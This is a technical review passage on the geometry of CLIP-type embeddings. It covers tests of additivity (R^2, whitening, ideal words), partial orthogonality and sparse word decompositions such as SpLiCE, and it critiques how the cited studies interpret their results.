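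If the embeddings were exactly additive, two captions with a cosine of 0.37 would each have a weight of about 0.60. The ideal weight is above 0.5 because the average of two different unit vectors is shorter than 1, so it has to be scaled up to the length of a CLIP embedding. The observed weights are lower than 0.60 because about 23% of the squared length of the joined caption's embedding lies outside any combination of the two parts. For ImageNet images, that share is 42%. The first caption also counts for more than the second, which wouldn't happen in a plain sum, although the weights vary a good deal from pair to pair.

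The test is also weak evidence about phrases such as "red car", because it joins two complete captions. The joined text repeats the wording of both captions, which can produce rough additivity even in an untrained text encoder. Running the same test on an untrained encoder would show how much of the 0.88 comes from training.

### Adding the embeddings of separate words

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) similarly measures the cosine between the embedding of a word pair, such as "duck, pond", and the sum of the two words' embeddings. Word2Vec, an older system with one fixed vector per word, scored about 1.0, and the language model BERT scored 0.79. The text encoders of CLIP-type models nearly matched Word2Vec.

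Word2Vec's score is nearly guaranteed, because it usually represents a pair of words by combining their vectors. BERT's score is also hard to interpret, because by the formula above, three unrelated vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.74 would score 0.79. The CLIP-type encoders received their words inside a standard image template, and this shared wording raises cosines too. Additive parts can point in the same direction, so high scores do not establish the paper's conclusion that foreground and background occupy nearly independent axes.

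*How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) includes more useful comparisons for transformer text embeddings. Using 300 phrases built from 12 colours and 25 nouns, it measures how close the embedding of "red ball" is to the sum of those for "red" and "ball", to that of "ball" alone, and to that of the mismatched sentence "color of door is green". If the sum were no closer than the noun alone, there would be no evidence that the sum captures the colour. Paraphrases such as "ball is red-colored" show how close two texts with the same meaning normally are.

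Even when cosines are high, the remaining error can also matter for retrieval. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) embedded descriptions of single objects, such as "large red rubber sphere", and used them to search CLEVR-HOPE, a collection of scenes with several objects. Used one at a time, these embeddings found fine-grained attributes almost perfectly. But averaging the embeddings of several objects into one query put the right image among the first ten results in only 9.4% of searches, compared with 23.0% for the CLIP baseline. If the embedding of a whole description were the rescaled sum of its objects' embeddings, averaging should have worked as well as embedding the description.

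This is compatible with the finding that a scene's embedding is close to a sum of one part per object. Those parts are fitted to the scenes, whereas the retrieval experiment used embeddings of separate phrases. Ideal words differ from actual words in the same way.

### The share of variation that a sum explains

A better score than the cosine is $R^2$, the share of the variation among embeddings that the additive parts explain. If $\tilde u_z$ is the sum of the mean and the ideal words for phrase $z$, and $\bar u$ is the mean embedding,

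$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_z\lVert u_z-\tilde u_z\rVert^2}{\sum_z\lVert u_z-\bar u\rVert^2}.$$

A score of 1 means the embeddings are exactly additive. The formula subtracts the mean, so the component that all the embeddings share can't raise the score. Rotating the space doesn't change the score either, so checking whether concepts line up with particular axes requires a separate test.

In the four-phrase example with red and blue cars and houses, the interaction residuals have a total squared length of 0.25 and the squared distances from the mean total 12.75, so $R^2$ is 0.98. For comparison, four vectors with no structure would have an average $R^2$ of about 0.67. Once we subtract the mean, four vectors can vary in three independent ways, and an additive fit accounts for two of them, one for colour and one for the object.

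In general, if factor $i$ has $n_i$ values, unstructured vectors on a complete grid score on average

$$\frac{\sum_i (n_i-1)}{\prod_i n_i-1}.$$

For five colours and four objects this is 7/19, or 0.37. For the 115 adjectives and 245 nouns of MIT-States it is 0.013. A given $R^2$ is therefore much stronger evidence of additivity on a large grid than on a small one.

We can roughly estimate $R^2$ for real text embeddings from the errors that Trager and colleagues measured on UT-Zappos. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.29, half the average squared distance between two captions. The error for sums of ideal words was 0.16, so $R^2$ is about $1-0.16/0.29$, or 0.45. Material and type, taken separately, explain a little under half of the variation among these captions. For unstructured vectors on the same grid of 16 materials and 12 types of shoe, $R^2$ would be 0.14.

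### Whitening and projection

A concept with a large effect can dominate $R^2$. If changing the object moves an embedding a long way and changing the colour moves it very little, the parts for objects may explain nearly all the variation, even if changing the colour has quite different effects on different objects. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) therefore whitens the embeddings first, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. In one of its invented examples, the embeddings contain no information about the second of two concepts, yet $R^2$ is 0.991. Whitening lowers it to 0.564.

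If embeddings are exactly additive, whitening leaves $R^2$ at 1. In our four-phrase example, whitening lowers $R^2$ from 0.98 to 0.95 because it gives more weight to the direction of the residuals.

Whitening is unsuitable for small grids of phrases. Once we subtract the mean from twenty vectors in 512 dimensions, they usually have no exact linear relation except that they sum to zero. Whitening then makes every pair equally far apart, whatever their original arrangement. For five colours and four objects, the whitened $R^2$ would be exactly 7/19 however large the interaction residuals were. Whitening needs many more embeddings than dimensions, and Uselis and colleagues have tens of thousands of images for each of their main datasets.

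Embeddings also contain information about things outside the grid, such as the lighting in a photograph. To exclude it, Uselis and colleagues train linear probes for every value of every concept and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the span of the probes' weight vectors. The resulting score, called projected $R^2$, describes only the part of the embedding that the probes use, so a score of 0.5 after projection and whitening doesn't mean that concepts explain half of the original embedding. Projection also discards any interaction that the probes can't detect, so it may make the embeddings look more additive than they are.

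### Why generalisation might require additivity

Uselis and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect additive embeddings. Suppose we train a linear classifier for colour and another for objects on photographs of a red car, a blue car and a red house, and then want both to work on a blue house. The authors require three things of any such system:

- *Divisibility*: the classifiers can assign every possible combination of values to some region of the embedding space.
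- *Transferability*: classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations label all the others correctly.
- *Stability*: training on a different permitted subset leads to the same predicted probabilities for every input.

For concepts with two values each, they prove that embeddings meeting these requirements must be additive. The step between one concept's two values must also be perpendicular to the steps for all other concepts.

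The proof relies on a known result about gradient descent. When a linear classifier can separate two classes perfectly, training it with the logistic loss turns it towards the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest examples of both classes. Those examples lie on the edges of the margin.

In the training set above, the blue car is the only blue example, so it must lie on an edge. If we train instead on a blue car, a red car and a blue house, the red car is the only red example, so it must lie on an edge too. For any combination, we can choose a training set in which it is the only example of its colour. Stability requires the separator to be the same for all these training sets. With the usual scaling, the colour score $w_{\text{colour}}\cdot z+b$ must therefore be $+1$ for everything red and $-1$ for everything blue, whatever the object.

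The vector $w_{\text{colour}}$ also points along the shortest line between the two classes. In the first training set, this line runs from the blue car to some point on the segment between the red car and the red house. By comparing the first training set with the second, Uselis and colleagues show that it must end exactly at the red car. The step from blue car to red car is then

$$z_{\text{red car}}-z_{\text{blue car}}=\frac{2\,w_{\text{colour}}}{\lVert w_{\text{colour}}\rVert^2},$$

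and the same argument gives the same step from blue house to red house, so the embeddings are additive. Changing the object leaves the colour score alone, so the step between objects must be perpendicular to $w_{\text{colour}}$.

Additivity alone isn't enough. For example, if the red car is at (0, 0), the red house at (1, 0), the blue car at (1, 1) and the blue house at (2, 1), the points are exactly additive but form a slanted parallelogram. Training on the two cars and the red house gives a separator that points straight up, because the red point nearest to the blue car is the red house, directly below it. Training on the two houses and the red car gives a separator that points diagonally. The two directions differ, so stability fails, as it does for any parallelogram that isn't a rectangle. The paper also proves the converse, that in the same two-valued setting, additive embeddings with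 perpendicular steps satisfy all three requirements.

The proof's assumptions are strong. Stability requires classifiers to give identical probabilities after retraining, which real classifiers achieve at best approximately. Without stability, linear classifiers can perfectly label constructed embeddings whose $R^2$ is as low as 0.32. The proof also keeps the encoder fixed and retrains only the classifiers, whereas CLIP's encoders are trained once, together. For concepts with more than two values, the authors adopt additivity with perpendicular steps as a natural extension and test for it, but don't prove that it is necessary.

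They prove that reading out $k$ concepts linearly requires at least $k$ dimensions, however many values each concept has. For example, three concepts with two values each make eight combinations, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are not enough. A stricter readout, which gives one fixed score to every correct value and another to every incorrect one, needs $1+k(n-1)$ dimensions for $k$ concepts with $n$ values each.

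The proof treats embeddings simply as vectors, so nothing in it is specific to images. In the paper's account of CLIP, however, the image embeddings must have this structure, and the text embeddings are the classifiers applied to them.

### Measurements on image embeddings

The main experiments therefore use only image embeddings, taken from CLIP, several of its variants, SigLIP, and DINO, a family of image encoders trained without text. Each of the three main datasets includes every combination of its attribute values. PUG-Animal contains rendered animals with varying backgrounds, sizes and textures; dSprites contains simple shapes; and MPI3D contains photographs of objects under controlled conditions.

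Across these datasets, the trained encoders had a projected and whitened $R^2$ of about 0.4 to 0.6. OpenCLIP with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the dataset, and every trained encoder scored higher than it on each dataset. The authors describe this as partial additivity. DINO's scores were similar to CLIP's, so training with captions can't be the only source of additivity in image embeddings.

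An untrained network is a much harder baseline to beat than unstructured vectors. Unstructured vectors would score about 0.003 on PUG-Animal before projection, because the dataset has 39,168 combinations and its additive parts have only 134 degrees of freedom. The untrained network presumably scores higher because the pictures themselves have some additive structure. Moving a shape or changing its colour alters the pixels in a fairly regular way, and random layers preserve some of that regularity.

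To test whether different concepts are perpendicular, the authors computed the centred part for every value and averaged the absolute cosines between parts of different concepts. The average was about 0.09 to 0.12 in trained encoders and 0.32 in the untrained one. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, so the parts are nearly perpendicular in the trained encoders. Random directions in 768 dimensions are even closer to perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.03.

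Parts of the same concept had an average absolute cosine of about 0.53 to 0.55. This figure is less informative because centring alone can produce high values. If a concept has only two values, its centred parts are exact opposites and have an absolute cosine of 1. Three equally spaced values give 0.5. PUG-Animal has two concepts with three values each, and MPI3D has one concept with two values and two with three.

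Many concepts also needed few dimensions. The six sizes in dSprites lay almost on a line, and the ten vertical positions in MPI3D needed four dimensions. Concepts without a natural order, such as animal type, needed more.

Probes also generalised better for encoders whose embeddings were more nearly additive. The authors trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another, unseen 10%. Encoders with a higher projected $R^2$ had more accurate probes on all three datasets. The relationship held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9%, though it flattened where accuracy was already close to perfect.

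This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that additivity causes the better accuracy. The same probes determine both numbers, since their weights define the space used to measure $R^2$. A generally better encoder could also score higher on both.

The authors also examined the residuals left after subtracting the additive parts. These were spread over many directions, with none dominating, and the authors conclude that the unexplained variation is unstructured. But the residuals would also fill many directions if animals and backgrounds interacted, with each of 68 animals changing in its own way against each of 64 backgrounds. Whitening makes such a spread more likely because it evens out the variation beforehand.

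### Text embeddings as probes

In an appendix, Uselis and colleagues replace the trained probes with CLIP's own text embeddings. For PUG-Animal they use captions such as "A picture of a small object" and similar captions for each animal, background and texture. The main results still hold. Encoders with more additive image embeddings classify more accurately, and parts of different concepts are closer to perpendicular than parts of the same concept.

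They repeat the analysis on ImageNet-AO, a collection of images labelled with an adjective and a noun. They use the 80 most common words of each kind, but many of the 6,400 possible pairs have no image. These gaps would make plain averages misleading, so they fit all the parts jointly by least squares to 3,243 images. Again, a higher $R^2$ went with higher accuracy. The untrained encoder had an $R^2$ below 0.1, and unstructured vectors would have an $R^2$ of about 0.05.

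For CLIP ViT-L/14, the average absolute cosine was 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives. For the untrained encoder, it was 0.49 both within and across concepts. With 80 values per concept, centring no longer inflates the similarity within a concept, and the gap between within-concept and cross-concept similarity, which was large on the main datasets, shrinks to a few hundredths.

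These experiments use text embeddings to read images, but they split only image embeddings into parts. The results therefore show that text embeddings can pick out a partly additive region of the image space, but not whether the text embedding of "a small elephant" is the sum of a part for "small" and a part for "elephant".

### Partial orthogonality

*Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (Jiang, Aragam and Veitch, 2023) studies CLIP's text embeddings, but not whether they are additive. In its example, "eggplant" is more similar to "tomato" than to "ennui", mostly because eggplants and tomatoes are both vegetables. Once we account for "vegetable", "eggplant" and "tomato" should have little left in common.

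To express this with vectors, they choose a set of words $C$ and subtract from each embedding its projection onto the span of the embeddings in $C$. Two words $a$ and $b$ are partially orthogonal given $C$ if what is left of them is perpendicular:

$$\bigl(a-\mathrm{proj}_C\,a\bigr)\cdot\bigl(b-\mathrm{proj}_C\,b\bigr)=0.$$

This is the geometric counterpart of partial correlation. The authors chose it because it obeys the basic rules that any notion of independence should, such as symmetry: if $a$ is independent of $b$ given $C$, then $b$ is independent of $a$ given $C$.

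They then look for a word's *Markov boundary*, a minimal set of other words that makes it independent of all the rest. The strict definition doesn't work for CLIP because there are many more words than dimensions, so a word's embedding is usually an exact combination of other embeddings. They prove that the boundary words must then reproduce the embedding completely. They therefore require only that, after the boundary words' contribution is removed, the cosines between the remainder of the word's embedding and the remainders of the others average zero.

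Trying every set of words would take too long, so Jiang and colleagues use an algorithm that repeatedly projects out the span of randomly chosen words and looks for words that still resemble the target. It then searches subsets of these candidates for the one that leaves the lowest average similarity. For "eggplant", the best set includes "purple" and "vegetable", and for "zebra" it includes "striped" and "animal". They conclude that partial orthogonality captures semantic structure in the embeddings, but they also find that raw dot products don't always reflect meaning faithfully.

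The common component of text embeddings also affects this measure. If all pairs of words had a cosine of 0.51, projecting out any two words would lower the cosine between the others to 0.25, whatever the two words meant. A low average after projection is therefore weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing that "purple" and "vegetable" do better for "eggplant" than other candidates. Positive and negative similarities can also cancel in the average, and projecting out the mean embedding would bring the average close to zero for every word.

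The examples suggest that a few related words account for much of what "eggplant" shares with other words. This is closer to sparse combination than to additivity on a grid. But the test depends only on the direction of what is left after projection, so "purple" and "vegetable" could pass it even if they reconstructed only a small part of the "eggplant" embedding.

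## Decomposing embeddings over a vocabulary of words

Rebuilding a whole embedding from a few words is a harder test than partial orthogonality. SpLiCE, a method by Bhalla and colleagues, approximates an image embedding as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings from a fixed dictionary of 15,000 common words and phrases. For photographs of curly-coated retrievers, the main entries were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Other researchers have since decomposed text embeddings in a similar way.

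### Choosing the words

The vocabulary comes from the captions in LAION-400M, a large set of web images used to train many versions of CLIP. Bhalla and colleagues first filtered out captions marked as unsafe for work. They then pruned the candidates so that no two had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and dropped any two-word phrase whose embedding was that close to the average of its two words' embeddings. They kept the 10,000 most common remaining single words and the 5,000 most common remaining phrases, such as "birthday party".

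Centring images and words separately subtracts the mean image embedding from each image. To check what this removes, they decomposed the mean and got "flickr", "posed", "pics", "angle view" and "last post". The mean therefore seems to contain little beyond the fact that the input is a photograph from the web.

### The regression

Let $z$ be a centred image embedding and $c_1,\dots,c_K$ the centred word embeddings, all rescaled to length 1. Ideally, we would find the smallest set of words whose weighted sum reaches some chosen cosine with $z$. That would mean searching through an enormous number of combinations, so Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier problem:

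$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \Bigl\lVert \sum_j w_j c_j - z\Bigr\rVert^2 + 2\lambda\sum_j w_j.$$

The first term is the squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds the same amount for every unit of weight and so pushes the weights of words that barely reduce the error to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer words. Adding the image mean back to the sum and rescaling gives a vector that can replace the original embedding.

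The weights can't be negative because it is unclear what "minus tiger" would mean. A negative weight on a word can't be read as its antonym, since CLIP doesn't place antonyms in opposite directions. Across 71 pairs of antonyms, the average cosine was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after it, whereas opposite directions would give −1. Words were even closer to their own negations, with an average cosine of 0.61 after centring between a word and the same word preceded by "not".

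If the dictionary entries were perpendicular to one another, we could solve for each weight separately. Writing $s_j=c_j\cdot z$ for the score of word $j$, the best weight is

$$w_j=\max(0,\ s_j-\lambda).$$

Suppose an image scores 0.7 for "car", 0.5 for "red" and 0.2 for "street", and $\lambda$ is 0.25. The weights are then 0.45, 0.25 and 0. The penalty shrinks the weighted sum to about half the length of $z$, which rescaling corrects. The cosine between the sum and $z$ is 0.85, and the highest possible using only "car" and "red" is 0.86.

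### What near-synonyms do to the weights

The embeddings of real words are not perpendicular. Suppose we add "automobile" to the dictionary, with a cosine of 0.9 to "car" and 0 to the other words. The score of "car" stays at 0.7, and the score of "automobile" differs slightly from that.

| Score of "automobile" | Weight of "car" | Weight of "automobile" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
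| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 |

A difference of 0.05 in one score reduces the weight of "automobile" from an equal share to zero. If the two scores were reversed, "car" would get zero weight instead. So a weight of zero doesn't mean that a concept is absent from the image, and two nearly identical images can get different words. Pruning the vocabulary removes the worst cases. Centring also helps, because it lowers the cosine similarities between related words.

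Methods that use the scores directly have the opposite problem of finding too many concepts. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) match images and videos to words by cosine similarity and observe that synonyms cause this problem by pushing the scores towards uniformly positive values. They train a small network to reduce the scores. Regression handles synonyms automatically, because "automobile" explains little more once "car" has a large weight.

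### When a short sum should exist

To state their four conditions for sparse combination precisely, Bhalla and colleagues model every image and caption as generated from a list $\omega$ of concept strengths and details $\epsilon$ that carry no meaning, such as camera angle or the choice between two synonyms.

1. Only a few entries of $\omega$ are nonzero.
2. The encoders respond to $\omega$ and ignore $\epsilon$.
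3. The embeddings are linear functions of $\omega$.
4. An image and a text with the same $\omega$ get the same embedding.

These conditions guarantee a sparse decomposition. By the second and third conditions, an image embedding is the sum of one vector per concept, each multiplied by that concept's strength. The first condition means that this sum has few terms, and the fourth lets us replace each concept's image vector with its text vector.

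The full proof in the appendix adds a fifth condition, that the text vector for a concept is the embedding of the corresponding word. This is doubtful, because Trager and colleagues showed with shoe captions that the embeddings of actual words can be very poor parts even when ideal words fit fairly well.

The third condition can't hold exactly either. Doubling every concept strength would double the output of a linear encoder, but CLIP's embeddings always have length 1. Bhalla and colleagues support this condition with their test of joined captions and images.

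### Accurate labels from poor reconstructions

The SpLiCE paper tests its method on OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, usually with $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.3, which leaves 5 to 20 words per image. For comparison, it also decomposes the images over 15,000 random directions and over dictionaries learned from MSCOCO embeddings.

The main finding is that zero-shot accuracy with so few words stayed close to CLIP's and was much better than with the other dictionaries, even though the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original embeddings was often no higher than with random directions.

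The table gives the zero-shot accuracy on four further image collections, for which they used 20 to 35 words.

| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SUN397 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| STL10 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| VOC2007 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A linear probe trained on CLIP's original embeddings of CIFAR100 scored 0.97 on those embeddings and 0.96 on embeddings rebuilt as sums of about three words.

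A dictionary of random directions, which have no meaning, is a surprisingly strong baseline for cosine similarity. Among 15,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest one to a given vector has a cosine of about 0.17 with it and accounts for 3% of its squared length. If we repeatedly add the direction that best fits the remainder, 20 directions account for about 45% of the squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.67 between the reconstruction and the original vector.

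Accuracy can stay high even when the reconstruction is poor, because zero-shot classification uses only a small part of the embedding. The label depends on the differences between the image's scores for the captions. CIFAR100 has 100 captions, and the differences between their embeddings span at most 99 of the 512 dimensions. Reconstruction errors perpendicular to all of these differences don't change any label.

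### What the words leave out

Bhalla and colleagues think the part of the embedding that SpLiCE leaves out is mostly non-semantic. In their view, SpLiCE recovers the meaning, and CLIP violates the second condition by also encoding details such as lighting.

Their accuracy results are compatible with this but show only that the missing part matters little for the labels tested. An embedding could also encode how many dogs there are or which one is wearing a collar, and neither would affect a classifier choosing between "dog" and "cat".

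There is also direct evidence that the vocabulary misses some meaning. Many ImageNet classes are species or breeds, such as "red-breasted merganser", that no common one- or two-word phrase describes. When Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary, accuracy on ImageNet rose significantly, so the image embeddings already contained information that the original vocabulary did not capture.

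The problem is worse for fine distinctions. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tested SpLiCE with its default settings on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. SpLiCE scored 0.070 and CLIP scored 0.474, measured as the harmonic mean of the accuracy on two groups of classes. Their test used a different version of CLIP, but Bhalla and colleagues had found broadly similar results for SpLiCE with that type of encoder, so the choice of encoder probably doesn't fully explain the low score.

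Bhalla and colleagues also measured how SpLiCE's results depend on the size of its vocabulary. On CIFAR100, cutting it from 10,000 words to 5,000 lowered accuracy but left the cosine unchanged, so the removed words evidently mattered for meaning in a way the cosine didn't measure. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence of how much or how little meaning is missing. The cosine also depends on the size of the embeddings. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), which uses a different decomposition, found lower cosines for ViT-L/14, with 768 dimensions, than for ViT-B/32, with 512, at the same number of concepts.

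Peirone and colleagues offer a third explanation. They argue that image and text embeddings have different geometries, so no linear combination of word embeddings can fully reconstruct an image embedding. In their method, they rotate the word vectors and try to preserve the similarities between images rather than reconstruct each embedding exactly.

These explanations can all be true together. The experiments show that some of what SpLiCE leaves out is meaningful, but they don't measure how much. We can't determine this by allowing more words. With 512 words per image, SpLiCE matched CLIP's accuracy of 0.552 on ImageNet, but any 512 linearly independent vectors span the entire space, so we learn little about those particular words from the match.

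The remaining ablations test the other design choices on images:

- *Dictionary*: replacing the caption words with concepts that a language model had generated made both accuracy and cosine significantly worse. Words from MSCOCO captions worked as well as words from LAION, at the same vocabulary size.
- *Sign*: allowing negative weights raised the cosine slightly, but the selected words matched human captions less well, because negative weights often fell on things that were not in the picture.
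- *Centring*: omitting the separate centring of images and words made accuracy, cosine and agreement with captions all worse.

### Zeroing the weight on glasses

An embedding decomposed into words can be edited by setting one word's weight to zero and rebuilding the vector. Bhalla and colleagues did this with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They zeroed the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" and measured how accurately CLIP still detected glasses. They also measured its accuracy on gender, which the edit should not affect.

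| Classifier and embeddings | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original CLIP | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Zero-shot, SpLiCE after the edit | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe, SpLiCE | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Linear probe, SpLiCE after the edit | 0.85 | 0.59 |

They describe the edit as surgical, and it did affect glasses far more than gender, though the probe also lost four points on gender. It is harder to tell how much information about glasses remained, because few people in CelebA wear them. *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (2023) reports that 6.46% of the people in the training set wear glasses.

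If the test images had similar proportions, labelling every image "no glasses" would score about 0.94, which is higher than the score for even the unedited embeddings. Labelling a random 28% of the images "glasses" would score 0.69. A score of 0.69 could therefore mean that no information about glasses was left, or that the classifier still detected every pair but also labelled many images without glasses as "glasses".

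If instead half the test images showed glasses, chance would be 0.50, and a score of 0.69 would mean that a good deal of information had survived. *Semantic Image Attack* tested its classifiers on 2,500 images of each kind. A balanced test like this, or separate error rates for people with and without glasses, would make Bhalla and colleagues' numbers much easier to interpret.

Some information about glasses may survive because near-synonyms such as "sunglasses", and words that merely tend to go with glasses, may keep their weights. However, SpLiCE discards the residual, which is everything outside the sum, including some of the concept itself. In the example with perpendicular entries, "car" had a score of 0.7 and a weight of 0.45, so the other 0.25 stayed in the residual. Zeroing the weight but adding the residual back to preserve the rest of the image would therefore restore part of the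 car.

A second edit aimed to reduce a classifier's reliance on backgrounds in the Waterbirds dataset, where most landbirds appear against land. Bhalla and colleagues zeroed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest" in a linear probe. Accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, rose from 0.48 to 0.60, though the probe still misclassified 40% of them. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell only from 0.98 to 0.97.

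### Recovering the words of a sentence

Text embeddings offer a cleaner test, because we know which words went in. In *FLiP*, Kesiraju, Yusuf and colleagues (2026) ran this test on SONAR, a multilingual encoder for text and speech that is unrelated to CLIP. They decomposed the embeddings of English sentences with SpLiCE and checked how many of the top-ranked entries were words or phrases from the sentence. They compared SpLiCE with a linear projection trained to predict a sentence's words from its embedding. Both methods used the same vocabulary of 10,000 entries.

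SpLiCE recovered 29.58% of the words and phrases, and the trained projection recovered 61.45%. At least in SONAR, a good linear readout can find many words that a sparse sum leaves out, and those words are hardly non-semantic noise. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SpLiCE, which was not trained on this task and would get no credit for returning "car" when the sentence said "automobile". It also gives no equivalent figure for CLIP's text encoder.

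### Class prompts before and after prompt learning

*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) applies SpLiCE to CLIP's text embeddings to study CoOp, a method for improving a classifier without changing CLIP. CoOp replaces the words around the class name in a prompt such as "A photo of a {class}" with learned vectors. These vectors need not match real words, so people can't simply read the new prompt.

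The study trained CoOp on 11 image datasets with 16 images per class, using CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. It then decomposed the text embedding of each class prompt, before and after training, using a dictionary of the 10,000 most frequent words in LAION captions. Because the prompts and the dictionary are both text, there is no modality gap to correct, and a single mean can centre all the embeddings.

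The rebuilt prompts had a cosine of 0.98 with the learned ones at $\lambda=0.01$, far below the 0.2 to 0.3 that Bhalla and colleagues used for images. But each was still a sum of about 450 words, which Kamiya and colleagues say is not a concise explanation.

The cosine of 0.98 is also less impressive than it looks, because the reconstruction adds the mean text embedding back. Ozdemir and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.69 between concept phrases in the same version of CLIP. Vectors that similar have a cosine of about 0.83 with their mean, so the mean alone, without any words, might score around 0.83.

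Training greatly changed the ranking of the words. On average, only 1.6 of a prompt's ten highest-weighted words were still in the top ten afterwards, and 6.8 had fallen below rank 100. The turnover was greatest for EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where an average of 0.3 words stayed in the top ten, and smallest for OxfordPets, where 3.1 did.

For the EuroSAT class "Annual Crop Land", the initial prompt had high weights on "farmland" and "crops", while the learned prompt gave more weight to "defend" and "baseman". For "2012 FIAT 500 Convertible", "fiat" and "convertible" kept their high weights, but the weights on "poles" and "typewriter" rose.

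Datasets whose overall distribution of weights changed more during CoOp training tended to gain more accuracy. Kamiya and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between the change and the gain, but it is based on only 11 datasets, one of which, EuroSAT, gained 60.3 percentage points. They call the association exploratory.

They also derive which words could most affect the loss. For an image embedding $f$ and a class prompt $z$, a small increase in the weight of word $j$ changes their cosine in proportion to

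$$f\cdot c_j-(f\cdot z)(z\cdot c_j).$$

The second term appears because CLIP rescales embeddings to length 1, so pushing a prompt further in the direction it already points has no effect. Suppose $f\cdot z$ is 0.25. If "farmland" has a cosine of 0.3 with the image and 0.6 with the prompt, the expression is 0.15. If another word has cosines of 0.25 and 0.1, it is 0.225, so the less similar word has more influence. This may help explain why training needn't strengthen the obvious words, although CoOp adjusts the prompt vectors rather than these weights.

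These results don't show that CoOp taught CLIP to associate cropland with baseball. Some of the change in top words may come from the decomposition itself, as Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge, because near-synonyms and other correlated words can replace one another in the regression. One could estimate how much by decomposing two ordinary prompts with the same meaning, such as "a photo of farmland" and "a picture of farmland", and counting how many of the top ten words change. The study also didn't test whether removing "baseman" from a learned prompt lowers accuracy. The safest conclusion is that the learned prompts are no longer close to what their most prominent words would suggest, and that a high cosine doesn't guarantee that those words describe the prompt faithfully.

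### Learning a projection to explain predictions

Ozdemir and colleagues explain CLIP's classifications without rebuilding the embeddings at all. They learn one direction $a_j$ for each of several thousand concepts and project both the image embedding $v$ and the text embedding $u_k$ of each class name onto these directions. The score for class $k$ is

$$\sum_j (v\cdot a_j)(u_k\cdot a_j).$$

Each term is one concept's contribution to the score. A large term for "a red head", for example, means that both the photograph and the word "cardinal" score highly on that concept. Since the terms add up to the score, the explanation is exact for this new classifier, but its accuracy for CLIP depends on how closely the new classifier matches CLIP.

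The concepts are phrases that GPT-3 had generated from class names, including 4,751 for ImageNet. Each direction starts as the text embedding of its phrase. Training balances two losses, one that keeps the directions near their starting points and another that makes the distribution of class scores match CLIP's. The method trains on 80% of a dataset's classes, and the table gives the harmonic mean of the accuracies on those classes and on the unseen 20%.

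| Dataset | CLIP | SpLiCE | Learned projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.270 | 0.403 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.389 | 0.682 |
| CUB | 0.474 | 0.070 | 0.465 |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.530 | 0.300 | 0.481 |
| Places365 | 0.362 | 0.282 | 0.352 |

The projection is also faster than SpLiCE, taking about 6 milliseconds per image compared with 339, because it doesn't need a separate regression for each image.

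Although the projection and CLIP have similar accuracy, they don't always predict the same label. Their predictions matched for 93% of images on ImageNet-100, but only 80% on CIFAR-100 and 72% on ImageNet-1k, so for more than a quarter of ImageNet-1k images, the projection explains a prediction that CLIP didn't make.

Without training, the method fails. On ImageNet-100, the original phrase embeddings gave an accuracy of 0.013 on seen classes and 0 on unseen ones. Ozdemir and colleagues say that the raw embeddings can't reproduce CLIP's similarities, and the shared component of text embeddings probably explains why. If every $a_j$ points mostly in one common direction, the class name with the largest component in that direction scores highest for every image. Predicting the same seen class every time would give an accuracy of 1/80, or 0.0125, on seen classes, very close to the reported 0.013.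 Centring the phrase embeddings first might have avoided much of this problem.

Training solves the problem, but the accuracy it achieves is weak evidence that the concept names are still right. Training only with the loss that matches CLIP's scores, which does not depend on what the concepts mean, gave an accuracy of 0.693, the same as CLIP's. Giving that loss more weight also brought irrelevant concepts into the explanations. Accuracy rose from 0.558 with 250 concepts to 0.672 with about 1,000, but only to 0.682 with all 4,751. This version of CLIP has 1,024 dimensions, so the number of directions may matter more for accuracy than the concepts they stand for.

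After training, the directions had an average cosine of 0.65 with the phrase embeddings they started from. Ozdemir and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the directions kept their original meanings, which is part of the case for naming them after those phrases. But two different phrases had an average cosine of 0.69 before training, so by this measure a learned direction is no closer to its own phrase than a different phrase typically is. This comparison isn't conclusive, because training may mainly have shifted the component that all the directions share and left the differences between concepts intact. Comparing the directions after centring would test that.

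The explanation for "cardinal" included the relevant concept "a red crest on the head" but also the unrelated "a pack of dholes", and images of the sea activated "a hammock" when none was visible. The explanations are also not sparse, with an average of 490 active concepts per image and a median of 190.

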